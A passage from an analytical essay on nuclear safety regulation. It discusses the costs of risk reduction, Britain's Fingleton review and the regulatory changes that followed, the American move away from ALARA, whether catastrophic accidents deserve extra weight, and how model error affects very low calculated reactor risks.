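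Later figures still show a large gap. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would cost $65 billion in 2020 and prevent 230,000 early deaths that year. That is about $280,000 per death, less than a thirtieth of the NRC's price. Both figures rest on calculated deaths. The air-pollution figure is an average over many rules, though, while the NRC's is the most it would consider spending to prevent one more death. Preventing one more death from air pollution would cost more than the average, because the last few tonnes of pollution cost much more to remove than the first.

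In England, the body that decides which treatments the health service should buy will pay around £30,000 for an extra year of healthy life. If a fatal cancer takes away fifteen years, British nuclear operators may have to spend up to £1.3 million per year of life at the risk limit and about £130,000 at the objective. British governments are therefore paying very different amounts for the same benefit. This doesn't prove that relaxing a nuclear rule would save lives elsewhere, because the savings would go to electricity customers, shareholders or taxpayers rather than to the health service.

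The official prices are therefore high compared with those in medicine but typical of safety regulation. The worst waste comes from measures that nobody has priced. Fingleton found that the British industry calculates its risks in great detail but seldom does the same for costs, and that most companies defend their decisions with qualitative arguments.

Regulators can also remove a rule once they see that it does little. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American reactors had to have equipment that slowly removed hydrogen from the containment. Later analysis showed that the equipment was far too slow to help in a severe accident and unnecessary in a mild one, so the NRC dropped the requirement in 2003. A case for relaxing the rules needs this kind of evidence, with a named measure, its cost, and a reason to think that nobody will die without it.

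### How much of the cost comes from regulation?

Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and sees regulation as a central reason. Dorfman (2025) replies in *Paul Dorfman on Bonfire of Red Tape* that the review offered no evidence that regulators, rather than incompetent builders and faulty designs, caused the delays and rising costs.

The most detailed American study, published by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues in *Joule* in 2020, supports neither side completely. It broke down the construction costs of American reactors over five decades. "Soft" costs, such as supervising workers and engineering done away from the reactor, accounted for more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. In recent projects,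 workers installed materials up to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's planning figures assumed.

Some of the soft costs may still come from regulation, however. If a rule changes halfway through construction, engineers have to redraw the plans while workers wait, and the extra cost is counted as engineering and labour. The years from 1976 to 1987 include the many new requirements that followed Three Mile Island. The study therefore rules out the simplest regulatory explanation, that reactors cost more because they contain more safety equipment, but not the possibility that changing rules raised costs through redesign and delay.

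Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that reactor construction costs had risen steeply in the United States but fallen in South Korea, where the same companies repeatedly built similar reactors. South Korea also follows the international principles of radiation protection, including ALARA, so ALARA alone can't make reactors expensive. But the Korean figures came from the industry, and some of the savings may have come from poor checking, since investigators discovered in 2012 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

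Hinkley Point C in Somerset can also be compared with Flamanville in France, where EDF was building the same basic design. EDF said in 2024 that British regulations had required 7,000 changes to the design, with 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete. By then its estimate of the total cost had risen from £18 billion to £31–35 billion in 2015 prices. Flamanville needed none of the British changes, yet its cost rose from €3.3 billion to €13.2 billion and it started twelve years late. An official French inquiry blamed an unrealistic first estimate, unfinished designs, weak management and a shortage of skilled workers, especially welders. British requirements probably made Hinkley Point C more expensive, but Flamanville shows that the design could go badly over budget without them.

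The clearest cost in Fingleton's review is the £700 million that Hinkley Point C is spending to protect fish from its cooling-water intakes, about 2 per cent of the station's estimated cost. According to the modelling that the review cites, the measures would save one salmon every twelve years and several hundred other fish a year. Any large power station cooled by seawater could face a similar demand, so the example has more to do with environmental law than with nuclear risk.

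Relaxing the dose rules would probably make reactors somewhat cheaper, but no study shows that it would make them cheap. Policy Exchange's *Realising the Fingleton Review*, which supports the reforms, warns that regulatory change might not produce new power stations unless the government also addresses finance, supply chains, skills and the grid.

### The British review and what followed

Fingleton's main numerical complaint is about the objective of 0.02 mSv a year for people living off the site, which ONR derived from a one-in-a-million risk of death. People in Cornwall receive about 8.3 mSv a year because of radon gas from the ground. Moving there from a part of Britain with an average dose would increase someone's yearly exposure by more than 250 times the objective. ONR says that inspectors use the figure only to decide when to stop asking for further reductions. Fingleton replies that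 ONR also describes its objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so companies design to them.

He also contrasts the objective with the 0.1 to 0.3 mSv that Canadian and Japanese operators use. But those figures are planning ceilings for a single site, and British health officials also recommend a ceiling of 0.3 mSv, which weakens the comparison. Britain's objective is strict, but American rules have had comparable design objectives since 1975, of 0.03 mSv a year for radioactivity in a reactor's waste water and 0.05 mSv for gases.

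Three of the review's 47 recommendations concern how much risk regulators should accept. In its March 2026 response, *Building our nuclear nation*, the government accepted all three in principle but changed two of them.

| | What Fingleton recommended | What the government promised |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ministers define tolerable risk for nuclear sites and direct regulators to treat any broadly acceptable risk as low enough, unless there are compelling reasons not to | An expert panel defines the terms by June 2026; ministers act further only if that fails |
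| 7 | Regulators review all their numerical targets, align them with international levels and stop guidance from working as a list of requirements | Regulators do so, following the panel, and publish in December 2026 |
| 8 | New regulations replace "gross disproportion" with a test of what is proportionate | New legislation defines "grossly disproportionate"; consultation by summer 2026, final version by the end of the year |

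The government's change to recommendation 8 could greatly affect how much owners must spend. Under Fingleton's test, the owner in the earlier example might have to spend about £4 million at the risk limit instead of £40 million. Under the government's version, the amount would depend on the definition, and a definition that set the factor at ten would leave present practice unchanged. The government also ruled out revising LNT, the legal dose limits or HSE's general framework for tolerable risk.

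Ministers also went further than Fingleton's risk recommendations by planning to give ONR a legal objective to advance the government's goals for growth, climate and national security. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), written by barristers, considers how far the reforms might weaken regulatory independence. That is a fair question, because an international convention that Britain has signed requires countries to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted the industry. Fingleton himself wanted ONR's safety decisions to stay free from outside intervention.

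The panel's definitions were still overdue when Wangmo reported at the end of September, but the regulators have continued without them. ONR told the Chancellor that month that it had published new guidance to make safety documents clearer and more proportionate, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). It has also published a policy stating that relevant good practice is a concept regulators use and that the law does not prescribe it.

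The most concrete change is in ONR's draft safety principles. Besides raising the off-site figure from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv, ONR (2026) proposes to raise the figure for site workers who do not handle radiation from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv a year. For faults that designers must plan for, the figure for people off the site would rise from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv. Under the draft, inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets these levels. That would give companies much of what Fingleton wanted from recommendation 6, though they would still have a legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable.

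The higher off-site figure carries little risk. If 1,000 people beside a plant each received 0.1 mSv a year instead of 0.02, LNT would predict one extra death every 250 years. At £2 million per death, avoiding the extra dose is worth £8,000 a year for the whole group. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR expected to publish the final principles in December (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

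### The case against the review

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study energy policy at the University of Sussex, set out the fullest criticism in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They object that the review never compares nuclear power with alternatives, which they consider cheaper and faster, and that it calls British practice overly cautious without making the evidence easy to check. They also object that it says little about rare reactor accidents with very severe consequences, though it doesn't deny that these can happen. They argue that ALARP developed over decades because of those consequences, and that risks officials at first denied have often turned out to be real.

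The complaint about evidence is justified. Fingleton acknowledges that his report does not cite the submissions or the material behind its case studies, partly so that people could speak openly. Campaigners who meet regularly with the regulator had already made the same complaint about his interim report, describing its statements as "no more than assertions" (ONR-NGO Forum, 2025). Not all opinion outside the industry was hostile. In *Nuclear regulations in transition*, the safety consultant Bishop (2025) thought the interim report made some valid points.

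The missing comparison matters because the harm from delay depends on what generates the electricity instead. One reactor at Hinkley Point C should produce about 12 terawatt-hours a year. If gas fills the gap, a year's delay could cause about 34 deaths at the European death rate for gas power, far more than an improvement in routine doses could prevent. If wind farms fill it, the delay would cause almost no deaths. Fingleton assumes gas, while Stirling and Johnstone assume renewables, but neither assumption will hold for every hour of the year.

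Their point about accidents is the most important one, but it doesn't justify the 0.02 mSv objective, which applies to the tiny amounts of radioactivity a reactor releases on purpose during normal operation. Raising that figure would not weaken a flood wall or remove a backup generator. The case for caution is much stronger for equipment that prevents core damage, because the chance of an accident is uncertain and the losses could run to hundreds of billions of pounds. A new legal definition of gross disproportion would cover spending on both routine releases and accident prevention, so it deserves more scrutiny than the dose figures have received.

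Stirling and Johnstone also suspect a military motive. They cite a study that found civil nuclear spending supports Britain's submarine industry by more than £5 billion a year. Such a motive might explain why governments want reactors, but it doesn't affect whether a particular filter is worth its price.

### The American proposal

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, describes LNT and ALARA as flawed and directs the NRC to reconsider both and consider replacing them with fixed limits. In both countries, one argument for building nuclear plants faster is that AI data centres will need the electricity.

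The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026). The department runs the national laboratories and the former weapons sites, and can authorise some test reactors without an NRC licence. In July 2025, its Idaho laboratory recommended ending ALARA and raising the public dose limit from 1 to 5 mSv a year.

The NRC's proposal of July 2026 is more cautious. It would keep LNT and the current dose limits but replace ALARA with a "graded approach", under which companies would have to take more precautions as their workers' doses get closer to the limit. The change would also apply to hospitals and universities that use radioactive materials. NRC officials concluded that ALARA can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit", and that the limits are already well below the doses known to affect health.

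Both reasons are weaker than they sound. Under LNT, small reductions in dose prevent some cancers even when nobody can measure the benefit. The American limit for workers is 50 mSv a year, two and a half times the British one. A worker at the American limit would reach 100 mSv in two years, and UNSCEAR considers the evidence of extra cancers reasonable at that level. At 5 per cent per sievert, each year at the limit would carry a 1 in 400 risk of a fatal cancer, more than twice the risk HSE calls unacceptable.

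Hardly any American reactor workers come close to the limit. Those with a measurable dose average around 1 mSv a year, and together they receive roughly 6,000 person-rem a year. If ending ALARA doubled their doses, LNT would predict about three more deaths a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, the added harm would be valued at about $31 million a year, or $330,000 per reactor. The NRC could defend its proposal by showing that ALARA costs more than that. This would be a better argument than saying the benefit can't be measured, but it wouldn't settle how to protect the few workers whose doses rose most.

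Doses might not double. McDermott reports that the NRC expects its remaining standards and the industry's habits to keep exposure down, and NRC chairman Ho Nieh does not expect major changes at existing reactors. He thinks clearer rules will mainly help companies designing small new reactors. Those companies also lack decades of habits to rely on, and shielding is much cheaper to include in a new design than to add later.

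The Union of Concerned Scientists objected to the executive order as soon as it appeared. Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, said the order would destroy the NRC's independence, let some projects bypass the regulator, and make a serious accident or release almost certain. The NRC tells such critics that it is removing ambiguity without changing the safety standard. The unchanged limits on routine doses give that answer some support. They do not address Lyman's main worry, because a regulator that has lost its independence could approve a dangerous design without changing any dose limit.

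The order gave the NRC eighteen months, until 23 November 2026, to finish its new rules. In late August, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) still described the end of ALARA as a possibility, and the NRC appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. Until one takes effect, the companies and hospitals that the NRC licenses must still follow ALARA.

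## Should many deaths at once count for more than the same number spread out?

Britain's government spends up to £2 million to prevent one expected death, so it treats 1,000 deaths in one accident as exactly as bad as 1,000 separate deaths. The Dutch risk criterion for hazardous sites treated the single accident as far worse. Economists define "catastrophe aversion" as preferring many small accidents to one large one when the expected deaths are the same.

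The usual formula gives an accident that kills N people a weight of

weight = N^a

If a is 1, every death counts the same. If a is above 1, the weight grows faster than the number of deaths. The weighted harm is the weight multiplied by the yearly chance of the accident. The table compares a hazard that kills one person every year with one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000.

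| | One certain death a year | 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted harm if a = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted harm if a = 1.5 | 1 | 31.6 |
| Weighted harm if a = 2 | 1 | 1,000 |

If a is 1.5, a government that would pay £2 million a year to remove the steady hazard should pay up to £63 million a year to remove the rare one.

In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) use a broader definition, under which one hazard is more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected deaths but the first one's possible death tolls vary more. The deaths don't have to happen at the same time or in the same place, which is important for reactors.

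The Dutch line set the highest yearly frequency for accidents with N or more deaths at one in a thousand divided by N squared.

| Deaths, N | Highest frequency on the Dutch line | Expected deaths per year at that frequency | Frequency that would keep expected deaths level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 | 1 in 10 million |

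In effect, the line treated each death in a 1,000-death accident as a hundred times worse than each death in a 10-death accident.

It was also a crude way to apply that judgement, because a site passes or fails at the one point where its FN curve comes closest to the line. Suppose the only possible accident at one chemical works kills 10 people and happens once in 90,000 years, so the works narrowly fails. A second works can have accidents that kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, each about as often as the line allows, and it passes. Yet if the harms are weighted by N squared and added up, the second works is more than two and a half times as harmful as the first.

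### Why a large accident might be worse than its death toll

An accident that injures hundreds of people within minutes can overwhelm local hospitals, so that some people die who would have lived if they had been hurt on different days. The Beirut explosion in 2020 disabled several hospitals just as thousands needed treatment.

A large accident can also destroy a community. In 1966 a heap of coal waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. If the same number had died in separate accidents across Britain, as many families would have lost someone, but no village would have lost so many of its children.

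People may also stop trusting the industry and the officials who said it was safe. That distrust is partly reasonable, because an accident such as Fukushima can expose faults that other plants share. But it can also lead to the closure of plants that the accident didn't damage, as it did across Japan.

The case for giving extra weight to deaths that happen at once is strongest for the most extreme disasters. Rheinberger and Treich discuss an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million Americans, about two-thirds of the population. The expected deaths are equal, but Sunstein thinks the second is much worse. That seems right, because the survivors might have no functioning country. No reactor, dam or chemical works could cause a disaster close to that scale.

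For accidents of the size industry can cause, the argument about hospitals and communities fits dams and chemical works better than reactors. The gas at Bhopal and the flood at Banqiao struck whole neighbourhoods within hours. The 16,000 deaths that Cardis and colleagues projected for Chernobyl are spread over 40 countries and eighty years. With the exponent a set at 1.5, those scattered deaths would count the same as 2 million separate ones, even though they would not fill emergency wards or empty villages. A reactor accident does displace people, close land and shut other reactors, but the scale of those harms depends very little on how many people the radiation kills.

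### What the extra weight costs

Someone who dies in a large accident loses no more than someone who dies alone. If a government spends £63 million a year to remove the rare hazard in the first table, it prevents one expected death a year. The same money would prevent about 31 deaths a year if spent on measures that cost £2 million per death prevented. People who did not know which hazard might kill them would have good reason to choose the second policy, because it would give them a better chance of surviving.

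The formula has a strange result for rescuers too. If a is 1.5, reducing an accident's death toll from 1,000 to 999 lowers its weight by about 47. By this measure, a rescue team should save one person from the large disaster rather than 40 people from 40 separate house fires. Few people who favour extra weight for catastrophes would accept that.

Not all the indirect harms grow faster than the number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1968. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft has a fatal defect, but nobody knows which. If they take separate aircraft, one of them will certainly die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that they all die; otherwise they all survive. Each person's risk of dying is the same either way, but flying together almost removes the chance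 of bereavement, so Schelling thought they should.

The American president and vice-president avoid flying together for the opposite reason. Losing both would harm everyone else by leaving the country without its leader or the replacement. In both examples, the sensible choice depends on how the deaths would affect the survivors.

### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

Many people who want to avoid catastrophes also want to share risk fairly. Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that these two aims can conflict. His *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980) gives power plants as an example of projects where a small group often bears the risk and a different group gets the benefit.

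The conflict arises even with two people. A government can either expose each of them to a separate 50 per cent risk of death or let one face certain death and keep the other safe.

| Number of deaths | Each faces a separate 50% risk | One faces certain death |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0 |
| One | 50% | 100% |
| Two | 25% | 0 |

Both options have one expected death. Most people would think it fairer to share the risk, but sharing it means accepting a 25 per cent chance that both people die.

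Now suppose that only the number of deaths matters, and write h(1) and h(2) for the harm of one death and of two. Sharing the risk is better only if

½ h(1) + ¼ h(2) < h(1)

which simplifies to h(2) < 2 h(1). Two deaths together must count for less than twice as much as one. In the formula N^a, this means that a is below 1. Anyone who sets a at 1.5 gets a weighted harm of 1.21 for sharing the risk and 1 for the certain death, and so should let one person die to avoid the chance of losing two. Keeney proved the general version: anyone who prefers equal risks, and judges the results only by the number of deaths, has to prefer gambling on a larger toll.

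The proof assumes that the two people's risks are independent, but in a disaster they seldom are. People downwind of a reactor or downstream of a dam mostly escape or suffer together. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017) therefore describes Keeney's result as of limited relevance to real catastrophes, and works out when the conflict persists among linked risks.

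Avoiding large accidents often doesn't conflict with fairness. Suppose a company keeps all its chlorine in one store beside a town of 1,000 people, and an accident there would kill everyone. If the company splits the chlorine among ten stores, each beside a different village of 100 people and each as likely to fail as the original, then expected deaths and individual risk stay the same, but no single accident can kill more than 100 people. A regulator could ask for this without being unfair to anyone. Keeney's result is a better argument against using N^a as a complete measure of harm than against trying to avoid large accidents.

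### Fair chances and equal outcomes

Fairness can mean that everyone has the same chance beforehand, or that everyone ends up equally well off afterwards. Keeney and Winkler (1985) separated these ideas in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, both have the same chance beforehand but they end up unequal.

| | Heads | Tails | Equal chances before? | Equal outcomes after? |
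|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die | Yes | Yes |
| Fair lottery | Only Ann lives | Only Bob lives | Yes | No |
| Chosen victim | Only Ann lives | Only Ann lives | No | No |

Neither equal chances nor equal outcomes, as an idea of fairness, supports catastrophe aversion. Each row has one expected death. Someone who cares only about equal chances has no reason to prefer either the shared fate or the lottery, while someone who cares about equal outcomes prefers the shared fate, which is the only row where both people can die.

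Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, describe the same choice facing the skipper of a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for places, or let everyone board and accept a 50 per cent chance that the lifeboat sinks and all four drown. Gajdos and colleagues think the answer depends on whether one wants to avoid catastrophes or to have people share a fate. They add that people care about dying alone, which no count of deaths can include.

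In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) objects to judging risks only by people's chances beforehand. He imagines a change in climate that will leave the world much worse off, either by hurting people in the tropics and helping those near the poles or by doing the reverse. If everyone has a good enough chance of benefiting, nobody's prospects look worse, so the change would count as harmless by this standard even though it is certain to do harm.

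For each possible outcome, Fleurbaey instead finds the level of well-being that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it. He then averages these levels over the outcomes. One way to find the level is to average the square roots of people's well-being and square the result. If living counts as 1 and dying as 0, the shared fate gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails, an average of 0.5. The lottery gives 0.25 either way, because one person always lives and the other always dies. The shared fate therefore scores higher, even though both people might die.

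He defends this by arguing that when everyone faces the same fate, the population is like one person taking a risk, and should be free to take it. He suspects that people want to avoid catastrophes no matter what it takes only because they worry that losing one generation would endanger the next. If so, he argues, the calculation should count later generations among the people who could be harmed.

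Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, leaves more room for catastrophe aversion. He uses the example of a food that may be contaminated and asks why an official might regulate it. The official might want to:

- avoid an outbreak that kills everyone, which counts against a shared fate
- avoid a gap between victims and survivors, which counts against a lottery and a chosen victim
- give everyone the same chance, which counts only against a chosen victim
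- spare each person from having to gamble with their life, which counts against a shared fate and a lottery

Bovens thinks the right concern depends on the case. An official might worry most about catastrophe if people could die, but about inequality if they could only lose money. He also thinks responsibility matters. If urban cycling and base-jumping kill the same number of people, he finds it reasonable to spend on protecting the cyclists first, because the jumpers chose a much greater risk. An exponent above 1 expresses only the concern about catastrophe, so a regulator who uses one leaves out the other three concerns on the list.

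### What people choose in surveys

In surveys, people have mostly preferred rare severe accidents to many small ones. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results published between 1981 and 2012. People preferred the more catastrophic option in 13 of them and the less catastrophic option in three, and the other three were mixed. These results mostly contradict the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which wrote in 1975 that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones did much more harm in total.

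| Year | Who answered | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 118 people | Should one unidentified person in 100 certainly die, or should all 100 face a separate 1 in 100 risk? | 100 chose the certain death |
| 1984 | Several hundred students | Is it better to reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300? | More than 70% chose the single deaths |
| 1988 | 53 people | The same question as in 1982 | 42 chose the separate risks |
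| 1991 | 22 senior French officials | What chance of 100 or 1,000 deaths is as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths? | Strong catastrophe aversion |
| 1995 | 222 people, about the London Underground | Are 25–30 deaths in one accident worse than 25–30 deaths in separate accidents? | 20% agreed; 67% thought separate accidents were worse |
| 2012 | Members of the Swedish public, and officials | Is it better to prevent frequent traffic accidents that kill one person or rare large ones? | The public chose the single deaths; about 40% of officials chose each option |

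The students in 1984 preferred to prevent single deaths even though the other choice had 10 per cent fewer expected deaths. On the London Underground, only 23 per cent wanted to spend a safety budget on large accidents.

Some of these surveys measured fairness more than attitudes to catastrophe. Hammerton and colleagues took the 1982 survey, reported in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, as evidence of catastrophe aversion. But the respondents were not choosing whether to risk a catastrophe. When 100 people face separate 1 in 100 risks, the chance of two or more deaths is about 26 per cent, and the chance of ten or more is below 1 in 10 million.

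The same problem affects results on the other side. In another question from the 1988 study, an official had a limited supply of serum for 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10 per cent risk of death, while larger doses for half would leave that half with a 5 per cent risk and the others with 15 per cent. All but one of the 53 people chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as accepting catastrophe, because equal doses make the death toll slightly more variable, raising the standard deviation from 2.96 deaths to 3. Nobody answering the question would have noticed or cared about that difference.

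The wording of the question matters at least as much. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent of participants chose the certain result, compared with only 22 per cent when they were described as deaths. In a later experiment that mentioned both, 43 per cent did.

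Whether people count many deaths at once for more also seems to depend on the hazard. Rheinberger's survey on road accidents implied an exponent of 0.84, while a 2006 survey about electricity, which included nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths, found catastrophe aversion. People who fear reactors may give extra weight to a nuclear accident without giving extra weight to large death tolls in general.

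These questions were hypothetical and mostly about fewer than 1,000 deaths, so the answers are weak evidence of how people would want a government to treat an accident like Chernobyl. They are still enough to reject the claim that regulators need a steep line because the public demands one. They also don't show that large accidents should count for less. An exponent of 0.84 would treat 1,000 deaths together as equal to 331 separate ones, but it probably reflects how hard it is to feel the difference between large numbers, which would make it a poor basis for policy.

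### Adding the indirect harms directly

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no function of N, the number of deaths, can measure what an accident does to society. One reason was that people treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. A crash on a familiar railway may kill many people and change little, while a small accident at a new kind of plant can change what people believe about every such plant. They wanted analysts to work out the events that would follow an accident instead of choosing an exponent for N.

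Past accidents suggest that no single exponent a works in a rule that counts N deaths as N^a. At the $10.4 million per death implied by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's price, Fukushima's $160 billion bill is equivalent to about 15,000 deaths, on top of the 2,300 linked to the evacuation. To match that total, a would have to be about 1.26. Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people and cost about $65 billion, so a would have to be about 3.6. Three Mile Island killed nobody in the accident, so its weight is zero whatever the exponent, although it led to years of new requirements for American reactors. The collision between a ferry and an oil tanker off the Philippines killed thousands, but no country gave up oil tankers because of it.

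The signal from an accident can also have good effects. American reactors became much safer after Three Mile Island, probably in part because of lessons the industry learned from it. A full account would subtract the accidents that those lessons prevented, and add the deaths from burning more coal if a government reacted by closing sound reactors, as Germany did. An exponent above 1 can't account for the benefits, because it can only make a fatal accident look worse.

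Regulators should therefore count each death once and add an estimate of the indirect harms. Analysts can roughly estimate the costs of evacuation, lost land, replacement electricity and hospital capacity. A regulator who includes these costs and also applies a multiplier to the deaths counts the costs twice.

The loss of a community like Aberfan is much harder to value, but leaving it out would be a mistake. A government could set an explicit sum for it, which people could dispute, and apply it only to accidents that would destroy a community. Applying an exponent to the number of deaths would also give extra weight to cancers scattered across a continent.

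## When the probability is not known: model error, sabotage and war

Counting each death once and adding the indirect harms works only if we know roughly how likely the accident is. For a new reactor design, that probability comes from a calculation that nobody can check against experience. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that when a calculated risk is very small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation can be much larger than the risk. They were writing about asteroids and particle colliders, but their argument is probably the best one for treating reactors as exceptional.

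### The chance that the analysis is wrong

An analyst who puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in 10 million a year has assumed that the analysis contains no serious mistake. Ord and colleagues write X for the disaster and A for a sound analysis, and split the true risk into two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first part is the analyst's figure times the chance that the analysis is sound. The second is the risk if the analysis is flawed, times the chance of a flaw. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 1 per cent, and the risk would then be 1 in 10,000:

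0.0000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000011

The risk is about 1 in 910,000 a year, eleven times the analyst's claim of 1 in 10 million, and nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The chance that a mistake made the plant look more dangerous than it is hardly matters, because the true risk can be at most 1 in 10 million lower than the claim but could be much higher.

Mistakes can occur in the scientific theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, or the arithmetic. The designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954 understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. The explosion was two to four times as powerful as they had predicted, and a Japanese fisherman died from the fallout. As an example of arithmetic errors, Ord and colleagues report that hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1 to 2 per cent of the time. They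 also cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, had about thirty steps and put the risk of disaster below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis had about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument.

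A reactor's PSA is far longer. The NRC's models missed nearly a third of the significant American near misses in one decade, so 1 per cent is probably too low an estimate of the chance that a PSA contains a serious flaw.

It is harder to estimate how dangerous a plant would be if its analysis were wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea how dangerous a collider would be in that case, but reactors have an accident record of one damaged core in about 4,000 reactor-years. The table uses that rate for a reactor whose analysis is wrong.

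| Claimed rate of core damage | If 1% of assessments are flawed | If 10% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2.4 million (Westinghouse's AP1000) | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 39,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 (average American plant in 2008) | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 23,000 |

If the chance of a flaw in the analysis is 1 per cent, the correction barely changes the figure for the older plants but raises the AP1000's risk 7 times. At 10 per cent, it roughly doubles the older plants' figure and raises the AP1000's risk 60 times. Before the correction, the AP1000 is calculated to be 48 times safer than the American average, but with a 10 per cent chance of a flaw it is less than twice as safe. The correction probably overstates the AP1000's risk somewhat, because even a badly analysed modern reactor is probably safer than the average one since the 1950s.

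The same reasoning applies to any hazard with a very low claimed risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies it to lawsuits over experiments, and mentions a physicist who put the chance that a collider would destroy the Earth below 1 in 10^40. Risk analyses of dams and chemical works can also be flawed, and some sites may have no analysis at all. Their owners seldom claim risks as low as a reactor designer does, so the correction is usually smaller, but this doesn't mean the sites are safer.

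### Safety that does not depend on the number

A regulator concerned about model error would achieve very little by demanding a lower calculated risk. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time for the plant with a claimed risk of 1 in 10 million.

| Change | Large releases per million years |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10 |
| The designer lowers the calculated risk tenfold | 1.01 |
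| An independent review halves the chance of a flaw | 0.60 |
| An extra barrier stops nine releases in ten, whatever started them | 0.11 |

Cutting the calculated risk to a tenth lowers the real risk by only 8 per cent, because the calculation leaves out most of the danger. The barrier lowers the real risk by 90 per cent, because it also works in accidents that nobody foresaw.

Engineers call this approach defence in depth. They try to prevent faults, then catch a fault before it becomes an accident, then cool the fuel if an accident happens, then hold in the radioactivity if the fuel melts, and finally get people out of the way. They design each layer as if the earlier ones had failed. Regulators also deliberately set some requirements without regard to probability. American regulations have long required the main safety systems to work even if any single part fails, and the emergency cooling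 to cope with a sudden break in the largest pipe.

The containment at Three Mile Island is the best evidence for rules that require several layers of protection. Fukushima is the counterexample, because one tsunami disabled several layers at once. Regulators should therefore consider what could do the same elsewhere before they require another layer.

Independent arguments help for the same reason independent barriers do. Ord and colleagues recommend having different teams repeat the calculation, using a second model that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, and appointing a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. They also suggest checking an analysis against small, common accidents, which for reactors means near misses.

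Layers and margins mostly make stricter numerical targets unnecessary. A target still helps find weak designs, since a design that can't get below 1 in 100,000 even on paper needs fixing. Below that level, a stricter target mainly encourages analysts to produce smaller numbers. ONR's draft requirement that companies show they have "practically eliminated" large releases is better because it also tests the analysis.

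Model error doesn't justify unlimited spending either. If a large release would cost $160 billion, as Fukushima did, a 1 in 10 million annual chance of one is an expected loss of $16,000 a year. Correcting for model error raises that to $176,000, so an owner should be willing to spend eleven times as much on preventing a release. In Britain, a regulator who makes this correction and then applies the full multiplier for gross disproportion counts some of the same doubt twice.

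### Better safe than sorry?

Some people would follow the precautionary principle instead of calculating the risk. Under this principle, governments should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. Few people object to a weak version. In a strong version, whoever wants to do something risky has to prove that it is safe. A European conference on the seas declared in 1994 that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" should stop an activity, a standard that would prevent anyone from building a reactor.

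Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, replies that the principle would also forbid banning reactors, because a ban would probably make a country burn more fossil fuel, which could cause catastrophes of its own. A principle that forbids taking risks forbids every option, including doing nothing. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one danger at a time, usually a new or vivid one, and forget the dangers of avoiding it.

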